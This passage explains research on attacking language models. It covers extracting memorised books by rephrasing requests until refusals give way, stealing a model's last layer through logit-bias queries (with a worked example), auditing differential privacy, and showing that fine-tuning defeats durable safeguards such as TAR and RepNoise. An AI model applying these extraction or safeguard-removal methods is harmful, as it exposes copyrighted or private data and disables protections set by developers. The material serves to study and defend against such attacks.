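In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed that commercial models could still leak very long texts. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many altered versions of the request until one worked.

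For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. They used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a fair ranking. The book was also an extreme case, as most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books they tried recovered 10% or less. All four companies have since released newer models, but the method still worked on some of the tested systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

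The results could matter in court. In two American copyright cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that a model could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court ruled that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published.

Exact matching can also miss valuable leaks. Barbero and colleagues, whose attack on chat templates recovers data from the later stages of training, compared matching by characters with matching by meaning. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a maths question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. The similarity was 0.70 on a standard character-matching measure, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, but 0.99 on a measure based on meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine tenths of the data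 their attack can extract. Matching by meaning can produce false matches, though, because two maths exercises can be very similar without one being a copy of the other.

### Accurate, faithful and exact copies

Success is easier to define in model stealing. An attacker who wants to steal the model needs only an accurate copy, but one doing reconnaissance needs a faithful copy that repeats the original's mistakes. An exact copy gives the same answer as the original to every possible input. Its weights may still differ, because rearranging a network's neurons often leaves its answers unchanged.

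In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Ilya Mironov used ideas from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, to make nearly exact copies of small neural networks. The networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. As an attacker gradually changes the input, the network's output follows a straight line that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 2x − 6) outputs zero until x reaches 3, then rises by 2 for every unit of x. Finding the bend and measuring the slopes on either side reveals the 2 and the 6. In a larger network, an attacker can use many such bends to work out the weights layer by layer.

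This does not work on commercial language models, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. These models take tokens as input, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount. They are also much larger, contain other kinds of components and return rounded numbers.

### Stealing the last layer

Carlini and colleagues, again including Jagielski, started from the model's output instead. Just before choosing a token, a language model has an internal state g, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies g by a table of weights W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, z = Wg, with one score per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of the open model LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

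Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). Three prompts produce these states and scores:

| Hidden state | Scores for the five tokens |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1, 4) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2, 7) |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 5, 10) |

The attacker sees only the scores. Each list has five numbers, but the third list is twice the second minus the first. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because each comes from a state with only two numbers. This means the collected lists have rank 2, so the width is 2. For a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists and sees where the rank stops growing.

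The same lists also give the attacker the last layer, W, multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G. Putting the first two lists side by side gives the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (−1, 2) and (4, 7). These rows differ from those of W but have the same relationships to each other. For example, the third row is the sum of the first two in both tables. The attacker cannot determine G from the scores, because a model with last layer WG and correspondingly adjusted states would produce identical scores.

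Real scores contain rounding errors, so the rank never completely stops growing, and the researchers instead looked for a sharp drop in how much each new direction contributed. On open models, this gave the width to within one or two, except for the smallest GPT-2. Its nominal width is 768, but the attack gave 757, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

Commercial services did not show users the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could give four tokens a bonus large enough to bring them into the top five, compare their probabilities with the original top token's, and subtract the bonus. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary recovered all the scores, apart from a constant added to each.

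With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

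The researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total and then deleted the data. They did not extract the other models' last layers, to protect those models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

The last layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though its width is a clue to the model's total size. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theory of stealing whole models, but for hidden Markov models and their generalizations, which are far simpler than modern chatbots.

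OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, making the attack harder or more expensive. One defense the researchers suggested was to stop users from combining score bonuses with visible probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker could still work out the scores by adjusting the bonuses until a different token comes first.

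Hiding scores does little against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Distillation can produce an accurate copy from ordinary text, without recovering any weights. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing weights is more dangerous than distillation. Barbero and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, describe distillation as common practice and warn that a competitor who uses it may be training partly on the original developer's data. When they trained a new model on data they had extracted, it achieved a meaningful part of the original's performance.

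## Testing privacy guarantees and safeguards

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have worked. Even with differential privacy, which promises protection against every possible attacker, one successful attack can refute the promise but no number of failed attacks can confirm it. Many other defences come with no proof, and people trust them only because the attacks tried so far have failed.

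### How a privacy audit works

Developers usually train models with differential privacy by using DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step, ordinary training takes a batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the model's weights. DP-SGD clips these changes, shrinking any above a fixed size, and then adds random noise to their total. A proof gives an upper limit on ε based on the amount of noise and the number of steps.

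By 2020, better proofs had lowered that upper limit on ε more than a thousandfold for the same algorithm, so the true ε might have been lower still. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) instead used a privacy audit, an attack that gives a lower bound on ε.

The auditor chooses a canary that should leave a strong trace in the model, then trains several hundred models with it and several hundred without it. Next, the auditor runs a membership inference attack on every model, flagging those whose loss on the canary is below some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is now the share flagged among models trained with the canary, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among the rest. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on these two rates gives

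ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Jagielski and his co-authors mostly left δ out. They often inserted several copies of the canary, so they also divided the result by the number of copies.

Suppose the TPR is 40%, the FPR is 2% and δ is negligible. The ratio of TPR to FPR is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. This refutes a claim that ε is 1, which would allow a TPR of at most 5.4% at this FPR, but not a claim that ε is 8, which would allow a TPR far above 40%. It also doesn't show that ε is 3, because a stronger attack might give a higher figure.

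These rates are estimated from a limited number of models, so chance can distort them. If an attack flagged one model trained with the canary and none trained without it, the formula would give an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that are reasonably consistent with their counts. With 100 models of each kind, a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 2% support a lower bound on ε of only about 1.5 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 of each, the bound is about 2.5.

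The number of models also limits what an audit can detect. Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 of each kind and wanted 99% confidence, so even a perfect attack could show only that ε was at least 4.54. They got that result from models trained with no noise. They chose the attack's threshold on a separate set of 1,000 models, because choosing it on the models they measured would have made the attack look better than it was.

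The bound depends heavily on the canary. An image with a standard backdoor pattern gave a bound of at most 0.11 on one dataset, even without noise, because clipping removed most of its effect. The researchers instead built canaries that push the weights in a direction where ordinary data varies very little, so even a small push is easy to detect. On a dataset of shopping records, with a proven ε of 4, these canaries gave a bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from an earlier membership inference attack.

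In the most favourable tests, the measured ε was about four to eight times lower than the proven one, so better proofs could not bring another thousandfold improvement. The measured ε also depended heavily on the models' random starting weights. With a proven ε of 8, the highest measured value was 1.90 when every model started from the same weights, but 0.20 when the starting weights varied most. The proof ignores starting weights, so the lower value might mean that varying them adds real privacy, or only that it makes the attack harder.

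Later audits closed much of the gap. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) started training from worst-case weights and audited only the final model. With a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of 7.21 and 6.95 on samples of 1,000 records from two image datasets, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets.

### An audit that found a bug

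If the measured ε is higher than the proven one, either the proof or the code is wrong. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and four colleagues, including Jagielski, found such a case when they audited a new training method. The method recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous best.

The researchers' canary was a single mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. Even after a very cautious allowance for sampling error, these counts showed that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The researchers admitted that they had trained an absurd number of models; training a thousand, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would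 have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

The code divided each example's contribution by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping it. It then divided by 4,096 again when calculating how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too weak. The method's developers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other implementations with very similar mistakes.

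They also pointed out that failing to refute the claim with their canary would not have confirmed it, because the guarantee covers every possible example and they had tested one. They had picked the canary by trying the attack on 25 images and keeping the best.

Some researchers now want such checks to be a routine part of software development. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) calls for a "privacy debugger" that inspects the code, because tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on software that chains many components.

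### Auditing with one training run

Earlier audits made no assumptions about the algorithm, so they needed thousands of training runs to see rare outcomes, which is impractical for large language models. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), again including Jagielski, reduced the number of runs to two in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. DP-SGD adds noise that follows a known bell curve, so an auditor can estimate the curve from common outcomes and then calculate how likely the rare ones are. The results came close to the proven ε on ordinary datasets and exposed bugs that earlier audits had missed. However, the auditor has to see every update during training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

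Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) needed only one run in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. They prepared many canaries and flipped a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, they scored every canary, guessed that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and made no guess about the rest. Because the coin flips are independent, one run with thousands of canaries can roughly replace thousands of runs with one canary each. Other researchers had already tried attacking many examples at once, but had no proof that the resulting bounds were valid.

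If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the probability that each guess is right to e^ε/(e^ε + 1). With ε = 4, that limit is 98.2%. An auditor who got 900 of 1,000 guesses right could conclude that ε was at least about 2.

The researchers tested the method on an image model with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples:

| Proven ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
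| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. For these figures, the auditor saw every training step and could insert updates that no real image would produce. The bounds were much weaker when the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, especially after the researchers added more ordinary training data.

Steinke and colleagues say they gave up precision for speed. In their example, an idealised algorithm had an exact ε of 4.38, but their method, with 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, could show only that ε was at least 2.675. The gap is mainly due to δ, because their proof has to allow for algorithms whose rare failures expose many canaries at once, even though real training probably doesn't behave that way.

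Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that part of the loss is unavoidable. One of their examples is an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen person's record. It has no finite ε when δ is zero, but a one-run auditor learns about only that record and must guess the others. An algorithm that usually publishes nothing and occasionally publishes everything will also pass most one-run audits.

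Interference between canaries is the biggest problem in auditing DP-SGD with one run. Suppose an algorithm reports only whether an odd number of people answered yes to a question. Differential privacy is meant to protect against someone who knows every answer but one, and that person could work out the last from the report. A one-run auditor, having randomised all the answers, learns nothing about any individual answer. Keinan and colleagues propose ways to reduce interference, including an adaptive audit.

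Developers can also aim for a low measured ε. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter to DP-SGD that discards unusual examples during training and leaves the proven ε unchanged. Audits of plain DP-SGD often come within 30% of the proven value, but a broad set of existing audits measured almost zero on the filtered version. The model may be more private, or the filter may just be good at removing canaries. Modi and colleagues consider both explanations possible and say the second would call for new tests. They tried canaries designed to get past their filter, which is the right kind of test, but people who want a defence to work may not attack it as hard as others would.

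### Informal privacy protections

Some developers try to protect private data by not training the final model on it directly. In distillation, for example, the "student" model is not trained on the data used to train the "teacher" model. Jagielski and others found in 2023 that the student can still reveal which examples the teacher was trained on. A private example affects the teacher's answers to other inputs, and the student is trained on those answers.

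Training only on curated public data has a similar weakness. Wahdany and colleagues show that the leak of private data depends on the selection method. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker with the scores can check which private image would produce each score exactly, and can rule out any that would have produced a higher one. Many private images are not the closest match to any public image, so they do not affect the scores. Another method averages over all the private images, which hides individuals better in a large collection. It still leaks badly when the collection is small, and a hospital with few images has the most reason to use curation.

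A service can also block any text in a model's output that exactly matches its training data. In papers from 2022 and 2023, Jagielski and his co-authors described two problems with such filters. They miss close paraphrases, in which the model changes a few words or the formatting. They can also make it much easier for an attacker to find out what was in the training data. If the attacker gets the model to repeat a chosen passage and the service blocks it, the passage was probably in the training data.

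### Safeguards on open-weight models

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Carlini, Jagielski and others showed in 2023 that specially constructed inputs could defeat this training, and warned that the failure of existing text-based attacks was not evidence of safety. An attacker can also change the weights of an open-weight model, and a little fine-tuning is usually enough to undo the refusal training. The developer can't withdraw access once the weights are public. Several groups have therefore tried to build durable safeguards that survive changes to the weights, or are at least much harder to remove.

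*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two of these safeguards, RepNoise and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). Jagielski was one of ten authors, and the Princeton members of the team ran all the tests on Llama models, the family that both safeguards were built on. RepNoise is meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful answers into random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first suppresses a model's knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to resist them. Its developers reported testing it against 28 attacks.

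The researchers repeated some of the original tests five times each, changing little except the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training data. TAR's model initially scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge, about what random guessing would score. Of the three attacks they repeated, two had failed in the original report and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the unprotected model's score. RepNoise also failed in some settings, where its worst run was about as harmful as the unprotected model.

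The originally reported figures were accurate, since they all fell within the range of the new runs. But an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so the attacker's best run is more informative than a typical one. Qi and colleagues raise the same objection to TAR's headline result, which is an average over the 28 attacks. Twenty of them were variations of one method on one dataset. The two attacks that worked best, as TAR's developers had reported, made up only a fourteenth of the average.

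TAR also had side effects. Its first public model scored 1.5 on a test of school mathematics, down from 74.4, often because it wrote nonsense. It also complied with 58.3% of the requests in one set of harmful prompts, compared with 22.2% for the unprotected model. Meanwhile, TAR's developers had found that biology texts had got into the data the model was supposed to retain, and they released a revised version. The revision fixed a weakness the researchers had found in the first model, whose biosecurity score rose above 45% when they changed the question format. The revised model still scored only 4.8 in mathematics, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish.

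Qi and colleagues credit both teams with important early work and with stating clearly what their safeguards were meant to withstand. They say the methods may improve, and may already make some attacks require more resources. They mainly advise developers to limit claims to a stated threat model and then test hard within it. They compare this to safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard that survives only accidental damage from an honest user fine-tuning a model for another purpose would still be useful if its developers described it that way.

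*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides more recent evidence against durability. Well-known attacks that need little compute still worked on TAR and a newer safeguard, though less well on TAR. Extra training only partly reduced the attacks' success.

### Unlearning

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a goal called unlearning. Qi and colleagues argue that neither really removes it. They fine-tuned models protected by each method on data with no harmful content, and much of the harmful ability returned. Unrelated training data could not have restored knowledge that was gone, so the safeguards had apparently kept it out of the models' answers but left it in the weights.

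A low score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge being tested or only the ability to pick the right letter. The model might still be able to explain the answer in its own words. That is roughly what happened with TAR's first model, which is why changing the test's format raised its score.

Another approach is to stop the model from learning the material. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others removed texts related to biological threats from the training data before training language models from scratch. The resulting models withstood far more fine-tuning on such texts than models with safeguards added afterwards, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. This is the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can last. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt. The data must also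 be filtered before training, so the method cannot repair a model that is already public.

In privacy research, unlearning usually means removing the effect of one training example, such as a patient's scan. An output filter only suppresses that example, while retraining without it removes its direct effect on the weights. Even then, Liu and colleagues found that a model can reproduce a deleted text if near-copies remain in the training data.
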